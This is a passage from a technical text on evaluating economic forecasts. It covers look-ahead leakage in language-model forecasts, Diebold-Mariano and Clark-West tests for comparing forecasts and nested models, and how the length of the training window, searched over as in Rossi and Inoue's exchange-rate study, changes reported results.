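Scoring a model only on quarters after its training cut-off removes the leak but leaves few quarters. In December 2026, with US GDP published up to the third quarter, a model whose training data end in December 2024 can be scored on seven forecasts made one quarter ahead and four made four quarters ahead. If the data end in December 2025, the numbers are three and zero. Most of the evaluations in the earlier sections had 40 or more. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reject the common practice of reporting results from before the cut-off and adding a small later sample as a check, because such a sample cannot reveal even a large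 memorisation effect.

The cut-off date is uncertain. OpenAI gave April 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo when it announced the model, but its documentation gives December 2023. Crane and colleagues found that recall errors for most series roughly doubled in the year before the cut-off, so the cut-off is also gradual. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend counting only quarters from the model's release date onward, which is safer but leaves fewer quarters to evaluate.

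Training a series of language models on text up to successive dates restores the pseudo-out-of-sample loop, with an expanding window of text in place of data. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of such models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists 26 of them, one for each December from 1999 to 2024, when its training text ends. *DatedGPT* (2026) adds twelve more, for 2013 to 2024.

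The models have only 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, which Eliseev and Seleznev say is several orders of magnitude fewer than modern language models have. He et al. therefore describe the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound. The yearly cut-offs also leave a gap in a quarterly evaluation. For example, a forecast made at the end of September 2015 has to use the model from December 2014. Alam et al. leave open whether the approach works for macroeconomic series.

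Removing names and dates from a text does not reliably stop a language model from recognizing the company or period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, places, numbers and dates from companies' earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. When it was given only one day's undated *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines, it named the right year 98 percent of the time for dates before its training cut-off and 29 percent of the time for later dates. A GDP series is probably no easier to disguise, because the collapse of 2020 is easy to recognize. Heavier masking removes information that a forecaster needs, so a poor result could come from the masking or from a lack of skill.

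Publishing forecasts before the outcomes exist is the only method that needs no assumption about the training data, but it is slow. Alam and colleagues sent about 10,000 hourly queries and got only 14 monthly outcomes, and by the time they published in January 2026, the model was more than two years old. Zhao and colleagues keep their test running so that the sample grows, but each new model needs a new sample.

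## Testing whether a difference in skill is more than chance

A model with a relative RMSE of 0.96 may be more accurate than its benchmark, or it may have done better by chance in the quarters scored. A statistical test estimates how often a gap at least that large would appear if the two were equally accurate, an assumption called the null hypothesis. Most researchers reject the null hypothesis when that probability is below 5 percent.

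### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, uses only the forecast errors. For each scored quarter the researcher computes the loss difference

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$$

where $e_{1,t}$ is the benchmark's error and $e_{2,t}$ the model's. A positive value means that the model was closer to the outcome. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the statistic is the average loss difference divided by its standard error:

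$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the loss differences and $n$ the number of forecasts. If the null hypothesis is true and $n$ is large, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the benchmark's mean squared error over 40 quarters is 4.0 and the model's is 3.7, which makes the relative RMSE 0.96. The average loss difference is 0.3. If the loss differences are independent across quarters and have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{40} = 0.32$ and the test statistic is 0.95, far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the same average and standard deviation, reaching 1.96 would take 171 quarters, or nearly 43 years.

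Even 171 quarters would be too few for a reliable test. If the true difference is 0.3, the estimate will fall below 0.3 in about half of all samples, and the test would miss the difference in those samples. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (80 percent power) needs about 349 quarters.

With 40 quarters the power is only about 16 percent. An average loss difference has to reach 0.62 to be significant, so every significant estimate in the model's favour is at least twice the true difference of 0.3. A test can also reject in the wrong direction and find the worse forecaster better. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) counts these cases separately, as "type III" errors. They make up about 1 percent of rejections in the example, but would make up nearly one in five if the true difference were 0.1.

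A test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good. Sitaula and Opitz compared their averaged neural network forecasts of the S&P 500 with a no-change forecast over 966 trading days. The no-change forecast had a smaller error than both kinds of network, with test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15. Sitaula and Opitz concluded that even this test set was too small to show a meaningful difference, and did not claim that the networks had matched the no-change forecast.

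### Overlapping forecasts and small samples

Forecasts several quarters ahead overlap, like the twelve-month forecasts in Montes-Galdón's study, so 40 of them carry less information than 40 independent ones. The standard error has to reflect this. The general statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the loss differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between loss differences $k$ quarters apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because good forecasts made $h$ or more quarters apart share no surprises.

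Suppose the forecasts in the example are for four quarters ahead and the loss differences have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at one, two and three quarters apart. The sum in brackets is then 4 times the variance, so the 40 forecasts estimate the average loss difference only as precisely as 10 independent ones would. The statistic falls from 0.95 to 0.47.

Small samples need another correction, because an estimated variance tends to be too low when the researcher measures deviations from the sample's own average. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997 to multiply the statistic by

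$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and to take the critical value from Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With 40 forecasts the factor is 0.99 one quarter ahead and 0.91 four quarters ahead. For 12 forecasts made four quarters ahead, as in Montes-Galdón's comparison with the SPF, it is 0.71. The critical value is 2.20, so the unadjusted statistic would have to exceed 3.1.

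*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses this version of the test to compare four machine learning models with a traditional benchmark. At each horizon the benchmark is either an autoregressive model or a vector autoregression, whichever had the lower RMSE. The test assumes that the researcher chose both forecasters before seeing the errors. Choosing the benchmark by its errors favours a model that was lucky, which makes the machine learning models look worse than they are.

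The sum of covariances can also be negative in small samples, and then the statistic does not exist because its denominator is the square root of a negative number. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens frequently at horizons beyond one quarter with realistic sample sizes. One remedy is the Newey-West estimator, which gives less weight to the covariances at longer lags and is never negative. The lower weights also make the estimate too small when the covariances are positive. In the example, with three lags, the estimate is 2.75 times the variance instead of 4 times, which raises the statistic from 0.47 to 0.57.

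### Two different questions

When forecasts come from estimated models, "equally accurate" can mean that the models are equally accurate at their true parameters, which a forecaster could know only with unlimited data. It can also mean that the forecasts are equally accurate as actually produced, including the error from estimating the parameters on a training window of limited length.

Kenneth West developed the theory for the first question in 1996. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, explain that the uncertainty of the average loss then has up to three parts: the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known, the uncertainty from estimating them, and the covariance between the two. The importance of estimation error depends on how the training window moves. When the evaluation sample is as long as the first training window, the part due to estimation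 alone has a weight of 0.61 with an expanding window, 0.67 with a rolling one and 1 with a fixed one.

A researcher can often ignore the extra parts. They vanish when the evaluation sample is short relative to the training window, or when the researcher estimates two non-nested models by least squares and scores them by squared error. The ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic is valid in both cases. The extra parts can matter when the researcher estimates the models by least squares but scores them by another measure.

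Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test for the second question. Their comparison includes estimation error no matter how many forecasts the researcher collects. In the working-paper version, Giacomini and White (2003) say they evaluate a forecasting method, which includes the model, its estimation procedure and the training window. A large, correct model with many imprecisely estimated coefficients would tend to win under West's approach, while a small, wrong model that forecasts better may win under theirs.

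They used their approach to forecast eight monthly US series from a data set of 146 variables. For the four price indexes, they could not distinguish three ways of condensing the predictors from a simple autoregression. For the four measures of real activity, Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards preset values, did best.

### A zero forecast against a rolling mean

The difference between the two questions is easiest to see in an example that McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, uses for simulations. A series varies independently around a constant mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. One forecaster always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average of the last $R$ observations. Their expected squared errors are

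$$\text{zero: } \sigma^2 + \mu^2 \qquad\qquad \text{rolling mean: } \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}$$

The zero forecast is biased, and the rolling mean has estimation error. They are equally accurate only if $\mu^2 = \sigma^2/R$.

Let $\mu$ be 0.25 and $\sigma$ be 2. The expected squared error of the zero forecast is 4.0625 at every window length.

| Window length R (quarters) | Expected squared error of the rolling mean | More accurate forecast |
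|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.200 | Zero |
| 40 | 4.100 | Zero |
| 64 | 4.0625 | Tie |
| 80 | 4.050 | Rolling mean |
| 160 | 4.025 | Rolling mean |

If the forecaster knew $\mu$, the mean would be the more accurate forecast. The answer to the first question therefore does not depend on the window length $R$, but the answer to the second does. Two researchers can test the same two forecasting rules on the same series, one with a window of 40 quarters and the other with 160, and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

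The differences are also tiny. At 160 quarters, the rolling mean's advantage is 0.0375, and a gap of that size would need roughly 3,000 quarters of forecasts to reach significance. In McCracken's 2019 simulations, the test's power to detect that the window differed from the one that produces a tie was generally below 20 percent with 175 or fewer forecasts, and ranged from 10 to 80 percent with 1,000.

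### Why the window must stay short

Giacomini and White's theory lets the number of forecasts grow while the window length stays limited. If the window grew too, the estimation error would vanish and the rolling mean would beat the zero forecast for any nonzero $\mu$, leaving no case of equal accuracy to test. The theory therefore does not cover an expanding window. In the example, the zero forecast is more accurate when the expanding window is 40 quarters long, and the mean is more accurate by the time it reaches 160.

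The window also has to be short relative to the evaluation sample. A 40-quarter rolling window with 100 scored quarters comes closer to meeting this condition than a 160-quarter window with 99. Clark and McCracken note that there is little evidence on how large the evaluation sample needs to be relative to the window. They have developed a test of the second question that allows expanding windows, but only for nested linear regressions.

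Rolling windows create correlation even between one-quarter-ahead loss differences. Two neighbouring windows of 40 quarters share 39 observations, so if the average from one is too high, the next probably is too. In principle the standard error has to allow for correlation at up to $R-1$ lags. For forecasts one quarter ahead, McCracken still found that the test rejected a true null hypothesis in 3 to 9 percent of samples, close to the intended 5 percent. At longer horizons it rejected a true null in as many as 20 percent of samples, though less often as the number of forecasts grew.

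Under the fixed scheme, the test eventually always rejects, even when the loss difference is zero on average across samples. The error in the estimated mean $\bar y_R$ stays the same throughout the evaluation sample, so as forecasts accumulate, the average loss difference approaches $\mu^2 - (\bar y_R - \mu)^2$. This value is almost never exactly zero in any one sample, so the test statistic grows in magnitude without limit.

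*Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives this counterexample to claims by Giacomini and White and by Diebold (2015). In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold had argued that a loss difference with a stable mean and stable covariances was enough for the test to work. For a neural network trained only once, like Fen and Undavia's, a significant result can therefore show that those particular weights forecast better, but not that training such a network is the better method.

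Giacomini and White also proposed a stricter, conditional version, in which nothing known at the forecast origin helps predict which forecast will be more accurate. For forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ and outcome $y$, the loss difference is

$$(y - f_1)^2 - (y - f_2)^2 = (f_2 - f_1)(2y - f_1 - f_2)$$

The expected difference between two forecasts' squared errors is zero at every origin only if the expected outcome always lies halfway between the forecasts. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, points out how unlikely this is for, say, the inflation forecasts of two banks. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the condition cannot hold with a rolling window. That claim is slightly too strong, because McCracken constructed an artificial series for which the condition does hold. Still, the hypothesis is almost certainly false, so we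 learn little from rejecting it. The test's power was also low, generally well below 25 percent unless there were 1,000 forecasts.

### Nested models

Many studies compare a benchmark with the same benchmark plus extra predictors, for example an autoregression with and without unemployment. The smaller model is a special case of the larger, with the extra coefficients set to zero. If those coefficients really are zero, the two models make identical errors at their true parameters. The loss difference is then zero in every quarter, so its variance is also zero and the Diebold-Mariano statistic, zero divided by zero, is undefined.

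When the coefficients are estimated, the statistic can be computed, but it does not follow a normal distribution. The larger model estimates coefficients that should be zero, so on average it forecasts worse. *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality* (McCracken, 1999) derives the distribution and tabulates critical values, which depend on the sample split and the number of extra predictors. The test is one-sided because extra predictors with no effect cannot improve the forecasts at the true parameters.

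Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, simplified the distribution. They use the statistic

$$F = \frac{P\,(\text{MSE}_{\text{small}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{large}})}{\text{MSE}_{\text{large}}}$$

for one-quarter forecasts from expanding windows, where $P$ is the number of scored quarters. With two useless extra predictors and errors of constant variance, $F$ follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and is symmetric around it. Its centre is $2\ln r$ and its scale is $2\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is the share of the sample in the first window. The next table applies this formula to 200 quarters of data.

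| First window (quarters) | Scored quarters | Chance that the larger model wins by luck | Relative RMSE needed for significance at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 10% | 0.996 |
| 100 | 100 | 19% | 0.991 |
| 150 | 50 | 28% | 0.983 |

An improvement in forecast accuracy of less than 1 percent can be statistically significant, because a model that adds two useless predictors to its benchmark seldom improves on it. Ordinary critical values are too strict for such nested comparisons, so a test that uses them can miss useful predictors. McCracken notes that Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee used normal tables for their nested models of advertising and consumption. The correct critical values would probably not have changed their main result, since adding advertising made the forecasts worse.

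With many extra predictors, the test can reject in favor of the larger model even when that model forecast worse than the benchmark. For ten extra predictors and a first window of 50 quarters out of 200, the 5 percent critical value of $F$ is about −4.9, so the test would reject even if the larger model's RMSE were up to 1.7 percent higher than the benchmark's. The rejection is still evidence that the extra predictors have some predictive value, because useless predictors would usually have raised the RMSE by more.

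### The Clark-West adjustment

Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a simpler solution in 2006 and 2007, which corrects the loss difference instead of the critical values. Let $f_1$ be the small model's forecast and $f_2$ the large one's. If the extra predictors are useless, the small model's error $e_1$ is close to pure noise. The large model's error is

$$e_2 = e_1 - (f_2 - f_1)$$

and its square is

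$$e_2^2 = e_1^2 - 2e_1(f_2 - f_1) + (f_2 - f_1)^2$$

The middle term averages zero, because nothing known at the forecast origin predicts the noise. The last term is never negative. It measures how much the estimated useless coefficients move the forecast, and it raises the large model's error. Clark and West subtract it:

$$c_t = e_{1,t}^2 - \left[e_{2,t}^2 - (f_{1,t} - f_{2,t})^2\right]$$

The researcher then divides the average of $c_t$ by its standard error, as in the Diebold-Mariano test, and rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5 percent critical value. The normal distribution is exact in large samples if the benchmark has no estimated parameters, as with a no-change forecast, and the larger model is estimated on a rolling window. In other cases, according to Clark and McCracken, it is a reasonable approximation for some combinations of sample split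 and number of predictors.

For the zero forecast and the rolling mean, the expected value of the ordinary loss difference is $\mu^2 - \sigma^2/R$, which depends on the window. The adjusted difference simplifies to $2y\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the rolling mean, and its expected value is $2\mu^2$ whatever the window. With a 40-quarter window and the numbers used above, the ordinary difference averages −0.0375 and the adjusted one 0.125. A researcher with enough data would find a significant Clark-West statistic for the rolling mean even though it is a worse forecast than zero.

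For this reason, a study should report the relative RMSE next to the Clark-West test. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026), which adds prediction-market data to a baseline model, reports both the one-sided test and the ratio of mean squared errors.

Clark and McCracken recommend simulated critical values where the tables do not apply, for instance when the variance of the errors changes over time. For forecasts one quarter ahead, their method works as follows:

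1. Estimate the small model on the full sample and keep its fitted values. Estimate the large model and keep its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution and add it to the fitted value. In the resulting artificial series, the extra predictors have no effect.
3. Run the whole forecasting loop on the artificial series and compute the test statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and reject if the actual statistic exceeds 95 percent of the simulated ones.

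Repeating the evaluation loop a thousand times is quick for regressions but rarely possible for a neural network that must be trained hundreds of times per evaluation. Clark and McCracken's proof also covers only linear models.

### Newer tests for nested models

Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic. This is meant to keep the variance from reaching zero, so that ordinary normal critical values can still be used. The researcher does not need to find out first whether the models are nested, and the test allows different estimation schemes and loss functions. Because the result depends partly on random numbers, two researchers with the same forecasts could get different results when the statistic is near the critical value.

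*Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) proposes four tests for models whose predictors are factors, a few series that summarise a large data set. It averages the two models' squared errors over different, partly overlapping stretches of the evaluation sample. The averages then differ by chance even if the models make identical errors in every quarter, so their difference has a positive variance.

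### The case against holding data out

Inoue and Kilian's objection to out-of-sample tests, that splitting the sample throws away information, has a precise form for nested regressions. The usual full-sample test of whether the extra coefficients are zero uses the Wald statistic, which measures how far the estimates are from zero relative to their uncertainty. Hansen and Timmermann proved that in large samples the out-of-sample statistic is a difference between two Wald statistics:

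$$F \approx W_{\text{full}} - W_{\text{first}} + q\ln r$$

$W_{\text{full}}$ uses the whole sample, $W_{\text{first}}$ uses only the first training window, and $q$ is the number of extra predictors. This form assumes constant error variance and a one-quarter horizon. In simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.93 to 0.98.

Suppose a researcher adds two predictors and starts forecasting halfway through the sample. The full-sample Wald statistic is 12, well above the 5 percent critical value of 5.99. If the statistic for the first half was 5, then $F$ is 12 − 5 − 1.39 = 5.6, which exceeds its critical value of 1.87. If it was 10, $F$ is 0.6, below the critical value, although the full-sample evidence is identical. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that starting to forecast after three quarters of the sample, rather than one quarter, loses as much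 power as discarding 42 percent of the data.

In a blog post on this result, Diebold concluded that comparing models out of sample loses a lot of power and "delivers no extra benefit", at least in the settings that Hansen and Timmermann consider. In his 2015 article, he stresses that he and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, and that full-sample methods are better for comparing models.

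One reply is that relationships change, as Stock and Watson found. In the second case above, the Wald statistic rose only from 10 to 12 when the sample doubled. It would typically have nearly doubled if the relationship were stable, so the predictors may have stopped working. Subtracting the early evidence wastes information if the relationship is stable, but it also makes the statistic respond when a predictor weakens.

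In *Comment*, their published reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) studied the effect of data mining. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and searched for the best regression among all those with four predictors. With four candidate predictors, only one regression is possible, and it appeared significant in the sample 5 percent of the time. With 25 candidates, the best regression appeared significant more than 70 percent of the time. For forecasts of new data, the search needed 20 candidates, or 4,845 regressions, before the best one passed the same threshold 5 percent of the time. It needed that many because estimation error worsens the forecasts of regressions with useless predictors, and a regression passes only if its luck more than offsets that error.

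This weakens Inoue and Kilian's argument that a researcher can search over out-of-sample results as easily as over in-sample results, because an out-of-sample search takes far more attempts to succeed. But the protection depends on using ordinary critical values, and Hansen and Timmermann point out that the Clark-West adjustment removes much of it by compensating the larger model for its estimation error. Researchers can also search over sample splits, and Rossi and Inoue (2012) warn in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that they can search over window lengths too. Ordinary critical values do not allow for either kind of search.

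The most convincing reply is that many users care about the forecasts themselves, which contain estimation error that a test of coefficients leaves out. Hansen and Timmermann make the same point and recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, since a model that fits poorly in-sample but forecasts well probably forecast well by chance.

The SPF panel has no coefficients to test, and neither does a language model that a researcher can only prompt, so comparisons involving either must rely on the loss differences alone.

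## How the window length changes the reported result

Exchange rate forecasting is the best-documented case of results that depend on the training window, because economists have tested the same few models on the same currencies for more than forty years.

### Exchange rates, one window at a time

*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) compared a range of exchange rate models with the no-change forecast. Three of the models came from economic theory and explained the rate mainly by money supplies, incomes and interest rates. The others were statistical, such as autoregressions. Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981, and forecast the dollar against the mark, the yen, the pound and a basket of currencies one to twelve months ahead. For the economic models, they used the actual future values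 of the explanatory variables, which no forecaster would have had.

None of the models reliably beat the no-change forecast. One year ahead, the no-change forecast of the dollar-mark rate had an RMSE of 13.0 percent. In one version of the three economic models, the RMSEs were 15.3 to 17.5 percent, or relative RMSEs of 1.17 to 1.35.

Only the rival models depend on the training window, and the windows in this study were short, the first holding 45 months. Meese and Rogoff recognised that noise in the estimated coefficients could explain why some of the models lost. They also tried an autoregression that down-weighted older observations exponentially ($\gamma = 0.95$), and it did no better.

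Later studies used windows of very different lengths. In Rossi and Inoue's list, Cheung and co-authors used 42 and 59 quarters, Chinn 45 quarters, and Gourinchas and Rey 104 quarters. Clark and West used 120 months, as did Molodtsova and Papell, while Qi and Wu used 216 months. These windows range from about 10 to 26 years. Most studies reported results for only one length.

Even the recorded window lengths are sometimes wrong. The list gives Meese and Rogoff a window of 93 months, but by their own description they added each new month to the sample without dropping an old one. The sample grew from 45 months to 99. They called this "rolling regressions", but it is now called an expanding window. Anyone replicating an older study therefore needs to check which months entered each regression and not rely on the word "rolling".

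*Exchange Rate Predictability* (Rossi, 2013) reviews three decades of this work and answers the question of whether exchange rates are predictable with "It depends". One factor is the window. The review cites Rogoff and Stavrakeva, who found that certain models' forecasting skill does not hold at every window, and Rossi and Inoue, who found that the same kinds of models have statistically significant skill at some windows. Both findings can be true, and a reader who sees results for only one window cannot tell whether they hold at others.

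### Searching for a window, and not searching

According to Rossi and Inoue, reporting results for only one window can mislead in two ways. Researchers who try several windows and report the most favourable one will find skill too often, and those who try only one arbitrary window may miss skill that another would have revealed.

In one simulation study, researchers generated series of 200 observations in which the null hypothesis was true and applied three kinds of test at the 5 percent level. With a single window, the tests wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in 3 to 7 percent of the samples, close to the intended 5 percent. When the researchers tried five windows (20, 40, 80, 120 and 160 observations) and kept the best result, the share rose to 13 to 15 percent. When they tried every window from 30 to 170 observations, it was 18 to 25 percent.

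Five independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false rejection 23 percent of the time. Tests on five different window lengths do so less often because the windows share most of their data, so their results tend to agree. Even in simulations that approximate an unlimited sample, a search over all windows between 15 and 85 percent of the sample produced false rejections in 10 to 28 percent of cases.

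For the second error, Rossi and Inoue simulated a predictor that works for a while and then stops. The table gives the percentage of samples in which a nested-model test with a rolling window found the predictor useful. The last two columns are for their proposed tests, which combine the results from all windows.

| Predictor works until observation | R = 20 | R = 40 | R = 80 | R = 120 | R = 160 | Largest statistic | Average statistic |
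|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never works | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 44.5 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| 80 | 92.5 | 90.2 | 23.2 | 20.7 | 23.2 | 93.5 | 64.7 |
| 120 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 33.2 | 33.1 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| 160 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The test loses most of its power when the window is at least as long as the period in which the predictor worked. If the predictor stops working after observation 80, the test detects its predictive ability in 90 percent of samples with a 40-observation window but in only 23 percent with an 80-observation window. With the longer window, the first scored observation is number 81, so the test includes no forecasts from the period in which the predictor worked.

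This kind of power is less useful to a forecaster than it seems. At observation 200 the predictor has been useless for 120 observations, so a significant result shows only that it once helped. The missed rejection should matter to a researcher who wants to know whether an economic relationship ever existed, but not to one who wants to forecast next quarter.

### A test over all windows

Rossi and Inoue's remedy is to run the search openly and to use critical values that allow for it. For a sample of $T$ observations, the procedure is:

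1. Set the shortest window to 15 percent of $T$ and the longest to 85 percent. With 200 observations, the windows run from 30 to 170.
2. For each window length in that range, run the whole forecasting loop and compute the usual test statistic.
3. Take either the largest of these statistics or their average. In a two-sided test, use absolute values.
4. Compare the result with the critical value for the largest or the average statistic.

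The range is also a choice, and they recommend 15 to 85 percent because a wider range made the test based on the largest statistic reject a true null hypothesis too often in small samples.

For two non-nested models, the statistic is the Diebold-Mariano ratio. For nested models, they use one that Clark and McCracken proposed in 2001:

$$ENC = \frac{P \cdot \overline{e_1(e_1 - e_2)}}{\text{MSE}_2}$$

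The bar denotes an average over the $P$ scored quarters, $e_1$ is the smaller model's error, and $e_2$ is the larger model's error. The average in the numerator is half the average Clark-West adjusted loss difference.

| 5 percent critical values | Largest statistic | Average statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Non-nested models, two-sided | 2.75 | 1.74 |
| Non-nested models, one-sided | 2.46 | 1.45 |
| Nested models, one extra predictor, rolling window | 5.21 | 1.72 |
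| Nested models, one extra predictor, expanding window | 3.06 | 1.46 |

With one window, the two-sided critical value for non-nested models is 1.96. A researcher who searches over all windows needs a difference 40 percent larger relative to its standard error for significance. The critical value for the average of the statistics across windows is below 1.96 because an average varies less from sample to sample than a single statistic.

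The theory behind these numbers is easiest to see for non-nested models. In a large sample, estimation error becomes negligible, so the loss difference in any given quarter is almost the same whichever window the researcher uses. The window then matters only because it determines where scoring starts. Increasing $R$ by one removes the first scored quarter from the sum. Across all windows, the sums form a path like a random walk, whose behaviour is known. Rossi and Inoue simulated 50,000 such paths, recorded the largest and the average standardised value of each, and used these to calculate the critical values.

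By the same reasoning, the correlation between the statistics for two windows is the square root of the smaller number of scored quarters divided by the larger. With 200 observations, windows of 40 and 80 leave 160 and 120 scored quarters, so the correlation is $\sqrt{120/160} = 0.87$. For windows of 40 and 160, it is 0.5. Trying two neighbouring windows is therefore almost harmless, while trying a very short window and a very long one is closer to running two separate tests.

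The test based on the largest statistic is too strict at longer horizons when the models are non-nested. With 200 observations, it rejected a true null hypothesis in 0.4 percent of samples for forecasts four periods ahead and in practically none for forecasts eight periods ahead, so it will miss most real differences. For nested models, Rossi and Inoue obtained critical values for longer horizons from a bootstrap, and false rejections stayed between 6 and 7 percent with 200 observations.

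Searching over every window also takes a lot of computing. With 200 observations and windows from 30 to 170, this requires 14,100 estimations per model at a one-quarter horizon, too many for most neural networks. A researcher who tries only five of these windows can still use the critical values for the largest statistic over the full range. The largest of five statistics cannot exceed the largest of all of them, so the test remains valid but is stricter than necessary.

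### Short windows need the opposite rule

This assumes that the window is a substantial fraction of the sample. When the window stays short as the sample grows, as in Giacomini and White's theory, Rossi and Inoue use the smallest absolute statistic instead of the largest, and reject equal accuracy only if it exceeds the ordinary critical value of 1.96.

If two forecasts are equally accurate at one short window, they generally differ in accuracy at every other window. In the earlier comparison of a zero forecast with a rolling mean, the two tied only at a window of 64 quarters. With windows from 40 to 80 quarters, the test statistics would grow without limit as the evaluation sample lengthened, except at windows close to 64. A test based on the largest statistic would then always reject in a very long sample, even though the null hypothesis is true at one of the windows. The smallest statistic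 stays moderate as long as the range includes a window where the forecasts tie.

In Rossi and Inoue's simulations, which covered ranges such as 20 to 25 observations, this rule rejected a true null hypothesis in 8 to 11 percent of samples with 100 forecasts and in 4 to 6 percent with 500. The intended rate is 5 percent, so the test rejects too often with 100 forecasts, although Rossi and Inoue describe it as conservative when there are few forecasts.

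A 40-quarter window in a 200-quarter sample could fall under either theory, so the researcher has to decide which question to ask. The largest statistic across window lengths is suited to testing whether a predictor has any value at its true coefficients, and the smallest to testing whether the forecasts, including estimation error, differ at every window length in the range.

### Ten currencies

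Rossi and Inoue applied their nested-model test to monthly dollar exchange rates for ten countries from March 1973 to January 2008. One model uses uncovered interest parity, the theory that the gap between two countries' interest rates predicts how their exchange rate will move. Rossi and Inoue had interest rates for eight of the currencies. The benchmark forecasts no change in the exchange rate. In the next table, an asterisk marks a result that favours the model at the 5 percent level.

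| Currency | 120-month window | Largest statistic | Average statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 15.6* | 73.1* | 7.1* |
| Italy | 12.3* | 25.0* | −2.1 |
| Japan | −5.9 | 10.4* | −3.2 |
| Sweden | −22.3 | 57.8* | −2.4 |
| Switzerland | −15.8 | 16.6* | −1.0 |
| United Kingdom | −20.6 | 9.1* | −11.7 |
| France | −13.5 | −1.1 | −12.3 |
| Germany | −17.3 | 3.8 | −11.9 |

With the usual 120-month window, the model beat the no-change forecast for two of the eight currencies. It did so for six based on the largest statistic, but for only one based on the average. Results were similar for a second model, which predicts exchange rates from inflation and output, based on how central banks set interest rates. It beat the no-change forecast for two of nine currencies at 120 months, seven based on the largest statistic and three based on the average.

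The Swedish krona shows how both results can hold for the same data. At one window the test statistic for the interest-parity model was 57.8, which is very strong evidence for the model, but at 120 months it was strongly negative, and so was the average over all windows. A significant largest statistic means that at least one window shows predictive value, while a significant average means that the value appears across the range. Only the Canadian dollar passed both tests with this model.

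Rossi and Inoue conclude that the evidence for predictable exchange rates is even stronger once researchers search over windows properly. In one sense it is, because they found 13 rejections in 17 tests, and models without any value would produce about one false rejection. The rates all involve the dollar and so are not independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for so many rejections.

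The results are much weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast these currencies, because a forecaster in 1983 would not have known which window would turn out best. As with the Clark-West test, a model can also pass when its forecasts are less accurate than a no-change forecast. *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting* (Rogoff and Stavrakeva, 2008) shows that this happened in several well-known studies, where the nested-model statistics were highly significant but tests that compared the mean squared errors directly were not. In Rossi's own 2013 comparison, which used rolling windows of half the sample, the interest-parity model showed almost no out-of-sample skill.

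According to Rossi and Inoue, the models tended to succeed with shorter windows, which suggests that the relationships were unstable and that short windows adapted to the changes. But shorter windows also add earlier months to the score, which could explain the result instead. For a currency with data for the whole period, scoring starts in 1978 with the shortest window in their range, about 63 months, and in 2002 with the longest, about 356 months. The interest-parity model may have worked better in the early 1980s than in the 2000s at any window length.

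### Why a longer window scores different quarters

A longer window delays the first forecast. In a sample of 160 quarters, from 1985Q1 to 2024Q4, scoring starts in 1995Q1 with a 40-quarter window, in 2005Q1 with an 80-quarter window, and in 2015Q1 with a 120-quarter window.

The delay can make the window length seem to matter when it has no effect. Suppose a model's forecasts were the same at every window length and its mean squared errors in each decade were as follows.

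| Decade | Model | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 3 | 4 |
| 2005–2014 | 8 | 8 |
| 2015–2024 | 6 | 5 |

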